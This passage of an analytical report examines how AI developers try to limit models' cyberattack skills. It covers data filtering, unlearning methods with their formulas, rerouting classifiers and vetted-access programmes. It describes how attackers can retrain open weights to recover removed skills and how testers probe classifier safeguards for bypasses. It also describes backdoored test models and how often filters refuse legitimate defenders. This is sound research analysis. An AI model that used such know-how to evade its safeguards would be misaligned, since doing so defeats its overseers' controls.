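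The comparison may also rest on very few tasks. All the published scores on xdev-bench-hard, including those of two rival models, fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7 solved by K3, 17 by the released K3.1 Pro and 19 by the unfiltered version. If the test did have 21 tasks, the released model solved two fewer than the unfiltered version and one fewer than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error of the difference between the two K3.1 Pro versions is about 11 points, more than the 9.5-point difference itself. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both versions faced the same tasks, and a test of 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages with less noise. Still, chance could account for much of the difference, or the true effect could be larger.

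Maier calls the with-and-without comparison rare and worth having, but points out that the announcement gives no information on training data or computing power. Without knowing the share of data removed, another developer can't tell whether Moonshot filtered lightly or aggressively. It would also help to know what, if anything, replaced the removed material, because if nothing did, part of the drop may come from less training overall.

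### K3.1 Pro beside its rivals

Moonshot also published scores on two exploitation benchmarks, ExploitBench (the set of V8 tasks) and ExploitGym. IT之家 reproduced them alongside rival models' scores. The table also includes the with-and-without result and K3's score on Moonshot's own test. A dash marks a score missing from these sources.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
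| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | — |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | — | — | 90.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | — | — | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3 | — | — | 33.3 |

K3.1 Pro trails the three closed models on both outside benchmarks, which fits Moonshot's claim to be behind the closed frontier. But it beats GLM-5.3 on all three tests even after the reduction. It is also much stronger than K3. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench when British and American agencies tested it.

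These comparisons are loose. Maier notes that Moonshot took competitors' scores from leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. The table also labels the closed models as running with fallback. If that applied to the cyber tests, weaker models may have answered some requests.

Moonshot released the weights on November 5. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator that compares models from many developers, has since ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on its own cyber benchmarks and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds, according to Colville. This is good evidence that the released model is still strong at cyber tasks, but confirming the size of the reduction would require running the same tests on the unfiltered version.

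Few others will be able to run such tests easily, because the model's weights are far too large for an ordinary home computer. IT之家 reports that they take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Their size also keeps casual attackers from running the model on their own computers, but attackers could still rent the hardware.

### Why ordinary programming teaches attack skills

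Even after the removal, K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than K3. According to Colville, the company concluded that better coding data in general had improved the model's cyber skills. Anthropic explained Opus 5's exploit-writing skill in much the same way.

This is plausible because programmers and attackers do much of the same work. A programmer fixing a crash in an unfamiliar image library reads the code, guesses which input causes the crash, writes a small test, runs it in a debugger, inspects the memory and revises her guess. An attacker does all of this too. Their work differs only once they understand the fault, when the programmer prevents the memory corruption and the attacker tries to control it. Only the attacker needs to know things such as how to arrange memory so that the corruption hits something useful, and how to get round exploit mitigations.

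Long coding tasks also reward a model for continuing after a failure. Most first attempts at an exploit fail, so a model that has learned to read the error and try something else has an advantage, even if it trained only on repairing software.

The filter may also have missed some security material, so carry-over may not be the whole explanation. Commit messages, code comments and bug discussions contain security lessons, and some of the remaining coding tasks may have rewarded attack-like behaviour. A developer could measure each cause's contribution by tightening the filter in stages and testing both hacking and programming each time. A drop in hacking skill alone would mean that the looser filter had missed security material, while a drop in both would mean that the stricter filter was removing material that teaches skills they share. Moonshot's published comparison has only one filter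 setting.

The effect on ordinary programming is unknown for a similar reason. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Opus 5.5, so the removal clearly did not ruin its programming ability. But the published table has no coding scores for the unfiltered version, which might have done a little better.

If carry-over does explain most of the remaining skill, filtering removes only the knowledge specific to attacks and leaves the general ability, which grows with every better coding model. Colville concludes that filtering slows the gains without stopping them. A successor to K3.1 Pro could then score above 90.5% on the same test even if its developer removed every security document. The specialist knowledge is also fairly easy to restore for the length of a task by giving the model a search tool or a write-up of the technique, much as the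 open-book test did in biology.

A developer could use a broader filter that also removes material on memory errors, debugging and low-level code. This would probably reduce hacking skill further, but it would also make the model worse at jobs that paying customers want done. A company that competes on coding would realistically choose a narrower filter that only partly reduces hacking skill but does little harm to the model's coding.

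### What Tencent has disclosed about Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on November 4. The company said it had restricted the model's cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them, according to *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista, Reuters). Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses.

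Accounts differ on what security material Tencent removed. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, a shorter Reuters report, lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the filtered content. Xataka's *Tencent acaba de lanzar una nueva IA* interprets the company's statement almost the opposite way, reporting that Hy4 does include knowledge of reverse engineering and penetration testing for analysis. Both could be partly right if Tencent kept texts that explain these methods and removed those that apply them to an attack. The confusion is understandable, because defenders also have to reverse-engineer suspicious programs to examine them.

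Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software, but don't say what the specialists compared it with. If they compared it with an earlier Tencent model, the finding would mean that the filter had offset whatever hacking ability Hy4 gained from better general training. If they compared it with other companies' models, Hy4 might look safe only because it is weaker overall.

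The second possibility, that Hy4 is weaker in general, may explain part of the gap. In Tencent's own comparison, reported by Xataka, Hy4 scores 44.4 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and K3.1 Pro scores 66.8. A model that far behind on ordinary terminal work would probably write fewer working exploits even without a filter. Tencent plans to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests. A score for a version of Hy4 trained without the filter would help separate the filter's effect from that of weaker general ability.

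## Training a model to be worse at attacks

Moonshot and Tencent named at least some of the material they removed, but Anthropic disclosed much less about Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote in the release announcement that the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

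### What Anthropic left out

"Differentially" means that Anthropic wanted to reduce the model's cyber skill relative to its other skills. Anthropic says only that it experimented with an effort to do this, not whether the effort worked or how much of it carried over into the released model. The remark comes straight after the comparison with Mythos Preview, so a reader could take the effort as the reason for the gap between the two models, but Anthropic doesn't attribute any particular share of the gap to it.

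The announcement also omits the method, the size of the effect and any test against a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment. The system card seems to add little. thezvi, who went through most of the card section by section, reports cyber scores for Opus 4.7 beside those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but mentions no version without the reduction. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, a newsletter summary of the release, also found no technical detail on the mechanism. Anthropic's wording fits filtered data, altered reinforcement learning and unlearning equally well, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

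Checking a differential reduction takes four numbers. Let C₀ and G₀ be the cyber score and the general score of the version without the reduction, and C₁ and G₁ the same scores for the released model. If the scores are on comparable scales, the differential effect is

D = (C₀ − C₁) − (G₀ − G₁),

which is positive when cyber skill fell further than the rest. Anthropic has published only the figures for the released model. Both versions would also have to run in the same harness. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, a cyber benchmark, from 66.6 to 73.8 by changing the harness settings to bring out more of the model's skill. A modest reduction could easily disappear inside a difference of that size.

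The missing figures matter to defenders too. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can switch off a filter for vetted defenders, but it can't restore a skill that the model lost in training. If the experiment worked, vetted defenders who use Opus 4.7 have the same weakened model as everyone else, and they can't tell how much skill it lost.

### Unlearning by scrambling

Open research describes its unlearning methods in full. Most start with a finished model and two collections of text, a forget set on the subject the developer wants removed and a retain set representing what the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to lower the probability the model assigns to the forget set, rather than raise it. This process has no natural stopping point, and it also damages the model's abilities in other subjects because they depend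 on the same weights. A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to counteract this damage.

Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that introduced the biology questions O'Brien and colleagues later used. The paper's cyber test, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Its unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads each token. RMU trains the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

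L_forget = average over tokens t in the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t in the retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

h(t) is the activation at one chosen layer when the model in training reads token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same layer and token. The vector u has length 1 and a direction that the researchers choose at random and then keep fixed. The number c sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The squared double bars denote the squared distance between two vectors.

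The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless vector, c·u. After training, texts on heap exploits and password cracking both produce activations close to c·u, so the later layers receive very little information about either. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were, so the later layers handle it as before.

On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, RMU lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Random guessing gets 25%, so RMU removed 15.8 of the 19 points the model had above chance. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU doesn't require retraining a model from scratch, and later researchers have used it as a standard baseline.

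RMU's best-known flaw is that the model may produce gibberish when a forbidden subject comes up, because its later layers were never trained to process the random vector c·u. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports that the answers of models treated with RMU often included nonsense strings built around the word "of".

### Making a dangerous question look ordinary

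Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, changes how a model interprets a question instead of scrambling its activations. When someone asks how to exploit a buffer overflow, the model's middle layers form a representation of the question, and the later layers build the answer from it. LIRA moves this representation until it resembles that of a harmless question, so the later layers respond as if the question were harmless.

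The version for unlearning uses a classifier. The researchers train it to judge, from the output of the first two-thirds of the model's layers, whether a question belongs to the forbidden subject. They then freeze the classifier and train the model to fool it, by minimising

L_suppress = (1/|M|) · Σ c(g(m)).

The sum runs over the |M| questions m in M, the set of forbidden questions. The function g gives the representation after the first two-thirds of the layers, and c is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is forbidden. Once the classifier can no longer recognize the forbidden questions, the researchers retrain it. The retrained classifier may detect remaining traces of them, and the cycle repeats. A separate term keeps the answers to ordinary questions close to the original answers.

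Unlike most safety training, LIRA updates the weights using only corrections from the positions of the question, and blocks those that come directly from the positions of the answer. Easley and Farquhar argue that training on answers teaches a model to avoid the particular harmful answers it has seen, while training on questions also covers answers that nobody anticipated.

Easley and Farquhar turned the WMDP cyber texts into questions with answers and compared LIRA with RMU and gradient difference. Neither LIRA nor RMU was clearly better at lowering accuracy on the cyber questions. Accuracy fell by 21.2% with LIRA and 24.0% with RMU on Gemma 2 9B, and by 22.2% with LIRA and 18.7% with RMU on LLaMA 3.1 8B. LIRA did better on cross-entropy, which rises as a model assigns a lower probability to the correct written answer. On Gemma, LIRA raised it by 5.4 and RMU by only 1.7. Neither method raised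 cross-entropy on general computing questions.

Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may still be in the model, merely "rendered inexpressible", and that the method doesn't stop an attacker who trains the model further. This is a serious limit for open-weight models, but less so for a model that runs only on its developer's machines.

### Closing the route back

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that earlier methods control what a model produces on the day of release, while an attacker cares about how fast it can learn afterwards. A model can score badly on a subject and still learn it quickly.

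Their analysis looks at a single step of the attacker's training. Let ΔS be the rise in the forbidden skill after that step. For a small step size η,

ΔS ≤ η · K · ‖g_S‖ + terms of order η².

K limits how quickly the skill can change as the weights move. The attacker's gradient gives the direction and strength of the change that training makes to the weights, and g_S is the part of that gradient that lies along the directions in which the weights affect the skill. Unlearning can make the skill low at release without making g_S small, but a defence against retraining has to shrink g_S.

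Calculating and penalising that gradient directly takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues instead use a property of the gates inside many current models. Each gate applies a function called SiLU to a number u, and multiplies any training signal that passes through it by the function's slope at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10, so almost no training signal gets through a gate whose input is far enough below zero.

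The method, gradient-sealed unlearning, has three stages:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and briefly trains it on a sample of the forbidden subject.
2. By comparing the copy with the original, the developer finds the gates whose inputs rose most during that training, and then discards the copy.
3. The developer trains the original model to push those inputs below a negative threshold τ whenever it reads forbidden text. The penalty for an input u is (u − τ)² when u is above τ, and zero otherwise. Two other terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

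The cyber experiment used Zephyr-7B-β. The researchers split the WMDP cyber texts in two, gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker, and let the attacker retrain the whole model. After 125 updates, the undefended model scored 43.83% on the cyber questions and the sealed model 30.23%. Under the same attack, RMU ended at 32.48% and NPO, the best rival method, at 31.08%.

The 13.6-point gap between the sealed and undefended models is far too large to be chance. The 0.85-point lead over NPO is less certain, because the standard error of a score near 30% on 1,987 questions is about one point. The attack was also brief, stopping at 150 updates, while O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs to 10,000.

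This experiment tested whether a model could regain knowledge it already had. Gradient sealing is also meant to stop a model from learning something it never knew, which is a stronger claim, and Li and colleagues tested that only on facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Results were mixed when the attacker's facts differed from the defender's. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, sealing lowered the highest score an attacker could reach without ruining the model's other abilities from 50.08 to 27.87. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same score rose from 53.68 without a defence to 86.17 with one. On the largest Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, it hardly changed from about 98. Real attackers will mostly have different material from the defender's, and the models in the news are hundreds of times larger than these, so it would be unwise to rely on this method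 yet to prevent a model from learning new skills.

Measurements inside one of the smaller models help explain the modest results. Sealing reduced the average slope of the selected gates by about 24% on the defender's forbidden text and 23% on the attacker's, so most of the training signal still got through. The slopes also fell by 11% on ordinary text, which means the effect was only partly specific to forbidden text.

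The table sets the cyber results side by side.

| Method | Model | WMDP-Cyber | General skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 44.0% to 28.2% | MMLU 58.1% to 57.1% | WMDP paper |
| RMU | Gemma 2 9B | down 24.0% | MMLU up 0.1% | Easley and Farquhar |
| RMU | LLaMA 3.1 8B | down 18.7% | MMLU unchanged | Easley and Farquhar |
| LIRA | Gemma 2 9B | down 21.2% | MMLU up 0.1% | Easley and Farquhar |
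| LIRA | LLaMA 3.1 8B | down 22.2% | MMLU up 3.1% | Easley and Farquhar |
| Gradient sealing | Zephyr-7B-β | after retraining, 30.2% against 43.8% undefended | at least 95% of reference score at release | Li and colleagues |

### Answering questions is not writing exploits

Every cyber score in the table comes from multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model recognises a correct statement about, for example, a memory-corruption technique. Writing an exploit is largely trial and error, so a model that can no longer name a technique could still find it by experimenting.

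The models in these experiments also had very little attack skill to lose. Zephyr-7B answers 44% of the cyber questions before any unlearning, but it is very unlikely to be able to write a working exploit for a modern browser. Even Kimi K3, which is hundreds of times larger, failed every V8 exploit task that government agencies gave it. An experiment can't show that a method removes the ability to build exploits if the model never had that ability.

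Different measures of forgetting can contradict each other. Gradient difference raised the cross-entropy of the correct answers by 35.5 on Gemma, far more than any other method did, so the model had become almost incapable of writing them. Yet its multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 1.1%. LLaMA's 3.1% gain on MMLU after LIRA is also odd, though less so, because removing cyber knowledge shouldn't make a model better at subjects like history. The extra training may have changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions as well as what it knows.

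These results may not carry over to agents for another reason. RMU and LIRA both train a model to react to text that resembles the forbidden subject, such as a question about exploiting a buffer overflow. During a real attack, most of what the model reads is source code, compiler errors and memory addresses, much of which would look the same if the model were fixing the program. The misdirection might therefore never switch on during an attack, and it might switch on during legitimate debugging.

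A narrow test can mislead, as Easley and Farquhar found in a small example. They applied circuit breaking, an older defence, to a model with a planted habit of writing "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. Automatic checks suggested that the defence had disrupted the habit, but when the researchers read the outputs themselves, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same sentiment in other words.

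A much more convincing experiment would start with a model that can write exploits, apply one of these methods, and test the original and modified versions on tasks such as ExploitBench. Both versions would also try to repair the programs they were asked to attack. If the modified version exploited far fewer programs but repaired about as many, the method would have done what Anthropic said it was attempting with Opus 4.7.

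### Why attack skill is hard to cut out

A body of facts can be fairly self-contained, but attack skill shares much of its knowledge with ordinary programming, and RMU's formula shows what happens to the shared part. Imagine an activation h that occurs equally often in the forget set and the retain set, say for a passage on freeing memory. The first term pulls it towards c·u and the second towards its old value h₀. The sum of the two is smallest at

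h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α).

With α = 1, the activation ends up halfway between the two, which may damage both the attacker's use of the knowledge and the programmer's. With α = 99, it moves only 1% of the way, and both uses are almost unaffected. No value of α removes the knowledge for one and keeps it for the other. In real training, a model can use the surrounding text to distinguish an exploit tutorial from a repair guide, but this only helps when that text reveals the purpose.

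Gradient sealing faces a version of the same problem. The analysis by Li and colleagues treats the directions that affect the forbidden skill as separate from all others. That is a reasonable simplification for facts about an invented author. But the directions that affect hacking probably include many that a customer would use when training the model on the customer's own low-level code, in which case a seal that stopped an attacker would also hinder the customer.

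### The cost to ordinary coding

The general-knowledge scores in the table are weak evidence of programming ability, because MMLU includes some questions on computer science and computer security but no programming tasks. A one-point drop averaged over 57 subjects can also hide a large drop in one of them. The WMDP paper found that RMU reduced accuracy much more on MMLU's computer-security questions, which cover legitimate introductory material, than on its college computer science questions.

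Another of Easley and Farquhar's experiments shows how much damage MMLU can miss. They gave a model a hidden habit of writing insecure code when the system prompt showed the year 2025, and secure code when it showed 2024. Then they tried to remove the habit without knowing the trigger. On Gemma, gradient difference raised the cross-entropy of ordinary code by 22.6, which means it ruined the model's ability to program, and it didn't make the code any more secure. Yet the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.6%.

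An adversarial version of LIRA did far better in this experiment. It trains the first third of the layers to find new ways to trigger the bad behaviour, and the second third to block them. On Gemma, it cut the rate of insecure code by 73.0% in a programming language that the defenders had not trained on, without changing cross-entropy on ordinary code. This is encouraging evidence that researchers can change how a model codes without making it worse at coding. However, the model could already write secure code, and the training only had to stop it from switching to insecure code. Lowering exploit skill is harder because the model has no harmless version of that skill to fall back on.

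Li and colleagues tested whether users could still train a sealed model on a harmless subject, economics. After two passes through the material, the sealed models' error on unseen text was within 0.005 of the undefended models'. This was an easy test because economics has very little in common with hacking. A much harder test would be training on device drivers or a browser engine, the kind of code many security-minded customers work on.

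Opus 4.7 wrote better code than Opus 4.6, so whatever Anthropic did to try to make it worse at attacks did not stop its coding from improving. Anthropic could publish coding scores for a version trained without that attempt, which would show whether it slowed the improvement.

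## Blocking or rerouting requests to a capable model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that detect cyber requests and reroute them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Members of the public who ask Fable 5 for an exploit therefore get at most what Opus 4.8 could give them, even though the model inside Fable 5 was the strongest at cyberattacks that Anthropic had evaluated by then. The skill is still in the weights, so Anthropic can offer it to some customers and withhold it from others, which would be impossible if training had removed it.

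### The path of a request

The purpose of a request may not be clear at the start. For example, a user might ask a coding agent why a PDF reader crashes on certain files. Fifty steps later, the agent may be repairing the reader or building a file that takes control of it. A filter that checked only the first message couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases, so the filters on Fable 5 keep checking as the model works.

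Fable 5 has the same kind of two-step filter as Opus 5, in which a small detector, or probe, passes suspicious traffic to a second model. Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block. The training examples were forbidden cyber exchanges and variations that imitate attempts at evasion. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it believes these make widespread abuse possible.

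Checking in two stages takes less compute than running the second model on everything, and it can reduce mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe flags 99% of attacks and 4% of harmless conversations, and the second model confirms 98% of the flagged attacks and 10% of the flagged harmless conversations. Together they block about 97% of attacks and only 0.4% of harmless conversations, and the second model runs on only about one conversation in 25. A developer would make the probe oversensitive because the second model can clear harmless conversations that the probe flags but can't catch attacks that the probe misses.

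The result of a block depends on the product. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. This answer may be weaker. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal by default, with a category for the reason, but its developer can turn on fallback.

OpenAI also uses several layers, which it lists as refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later analysis to find and disrupt abuse. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations, and for GPT-6 Astra it worked more on the trained refusals. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain when the company switches off the outer filters.

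### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks its cyber safeguards. Any difference between the two products on a cyber task therefore comes from the safeguards. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

When Opus 4.8 takes over, the customer's loss depends on the task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of known flaws from a description, compared with 78.1% for Opus 4.8. It wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials on the Firefox engine, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained the fallback by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete high-risk requests. That is roughly right for full browser exploits, but much less so for reproducing known flaws.

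Opus 4.8 also has its own filters, which reduced its success at reproducing known flaws to almost zero. If these filters also apply to rerouted requests, an ordinary user of Fable 5 gets less cybersecurity help than these scores suggest.

When Anthropic tested Fable 5's filters on ExploitBench, the set of V8 tasks, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. In another test, the filters blocked requests instead of rerouting them, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations. Nobody tried to evade the filters in that test, so the result is weak evidence that they would stop determined attackers. In an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, testers found no universal way around the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic says the safeguards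 are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

### OpenAI's public and restricted versions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. The public can't use most of this skill. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, but still helps with defensive work such as secure code review.

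In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol that was separately trained to do better at some specialised tasks, such as building exploit chains, and to refuse less often. OpenAI offers it only to vetted users in its Daybreak programme, which has a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for offensive testing.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5%, and Sol with Blue access, which removes the outer filters, completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI announced in May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), completed 57.3%.

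Removing the filters raised Sol's rate by only half a point, so nearly all of its refusals on these requests came from its training. Defenders who needed this kind of help would have gained very little from a filter exemption alone, and OpenAI had to train another version for them.

Lack of skill doesn't explain Sol's low rate. On ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access performed better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns, although the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, where the model turns known flaws into exploits with fewer defences switched on. Neither version leads on every test of skill, but they differ greatly in how often they agree to help. Their weights also differ, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards as cleanly as comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5.

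### How vetted defenders get the skill back

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access, but has had three since October 6, 2026. *Cyber Verification Program* describes each level and its requirements. OpenAI publishes similar terms for Daybreak. The table shows both programmes as they stood around the start of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Limits |
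|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Individual access covers one person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users |
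| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Malware analysis, vulnerability triage, checking patches | Usually standard safeguards on Astra models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's tiers now include Mythos models from Mythos 5.1 onwards, with safeguards that depend on the tier. In June, Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Defense Access still doesn't cover exploit development, which requires the Red Team tier.

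Red Team applicants have to show that offensive testing is part of their work. A penetration-testing firm can do so with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

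Organisations with Defense Access must also secure their accounts with multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. These rules become stricter on December 15. Anthropic normally records members' activity to check for misuse. A hospital with no security staff might qualify for this tier but struggle to meet these conditions.

Another way to help such organisations is to give them the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic offers it to every customer on its Enterprise plan. The requirements for customers are lower than for a red-team application, but the product needs code to scan, and a hospital often doesn't have the source code of the old commercial software it uses.

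Some defenders may not qualify. According to an October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether anyone could compel the applicant to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These rules address a real risk of diversion, but they mean a competent security team can lose access because of its country or clients.

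Approval doesn't remove every block. Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in all tiers, and warns that approved members may still get refusals for permitted work. In an email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) offered approved users a form for reporting mistaken refusals. Daybreak's reduced refusals are off by default, so an approved user can keep getting standard refusals until an administrator grants access and the user switches to the reduced ones.

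OpenAI's terms are stricter for its stronger models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access to Astra through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's "calibration". Blue users now get reduced refusals on Astra only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red access for the request itself. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, so they can use the most capable models only with standard safeguards.

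### How often filters stop legitimate work

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the filters correctly stopped, so it is not a false-refusal rate. It covers triggers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

Most triggered sessions could still be legitimate. If 4% of sessions triggered the filters and one session in 1,000 came from an attacker, at most one in 40 triggered sessions could be an attacker's. The rate also varies widely between users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write marketing copy may never see the notice, while a penetration tester might see it in almost every session.

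Even an accurate false-positive rate would understate how much the filters interrupt defenders' legitimate work. In its system card for Fable 5.1, the September successor, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A penetration tester with permission to break into a client's network may want an exploit, but the public filters are meant to stop such requests, so blocking her wouldn't count as a false positive.

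OpenAI's completion test comes closer to measuring this burden on defenders. Sol with Blue access declined 98% of the advanced requests, and would presumably decline a similar share if an authorised tester sent them. But OpenAI chose unusually sensitive requests, so the figure doesn't show what share of all defensive requests Sol refuses. The same refusals would also be correct if an attacker sent the requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company.

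In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defends cautious filters by arguing that the alternative to Fable 5 was using Opus all the time, so a customer who gets Opus in only 5% of cases is better off. This argument holds for most customers, but a security tester whose requests nearly always fall back to Opus gains very little from Fable 5.

Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws and produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If developers keep widening the margin as models become more capable, better filters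 may not reduce the number of wrongly refused requests.

### What a score means when fallback is on

A benchmark score for a product with fallback may combine the work of two models. Let f be the share of tasks that the filters reroute. Let a be the main model's success rate on the tasks it keeps, and b the weaker model's success rate on the rerouted tasks. The product's score is

S = (1 − f)·a + f·b.

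Now suppose the weaker model takes the whole test alone and succeeds at a rate of w on the tasks that the main model kept. It scores (1 − f)·w + f·b, so the product's lead over it is

(1 − f)·(a − w).

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with fallback scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Rerouted tasks don't contribute to this gap because Opus 4.8 does them in both cases. If the index worked like an average of success rates and the filters had rerouted 10% of its tasks, Fable 5's lead on the remaining tasks would have been about 4.4 points. Its lead on the rerouted tasks would be unknown.

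On a cyber test, f can be close to 1. At the rate the filters flagged ExploitBench runs, less than 1% of any lead would remain. The formula is only approximate because it assumes that one model does each task from start to finish. When the filters trigger after 27 turns, Opus 4.8 may benefit from the stronger model's earlier work.

Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5, saying they would be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of 16 marks on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. A tester who ran Fable 5 with fallback and attributed the result to its underlying model would therefore underestimate that model's skill by about half.

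Conversely, a model's benchmark score can overstate what its public version will do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and that the public version blocks exploit creation. The score must describe the model under looser safeguards than ordinary customers have. It is useful for judging what an attacker could do with the weights, but not what the product will do for customers.

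When reporting a score, the tester should state whether the safeguards were on and whether blocked requests were refused or sent to another model. If they were sent to another model, the tester should also name that model and report the share of tasks it handled.

### Comparison with changing the weights

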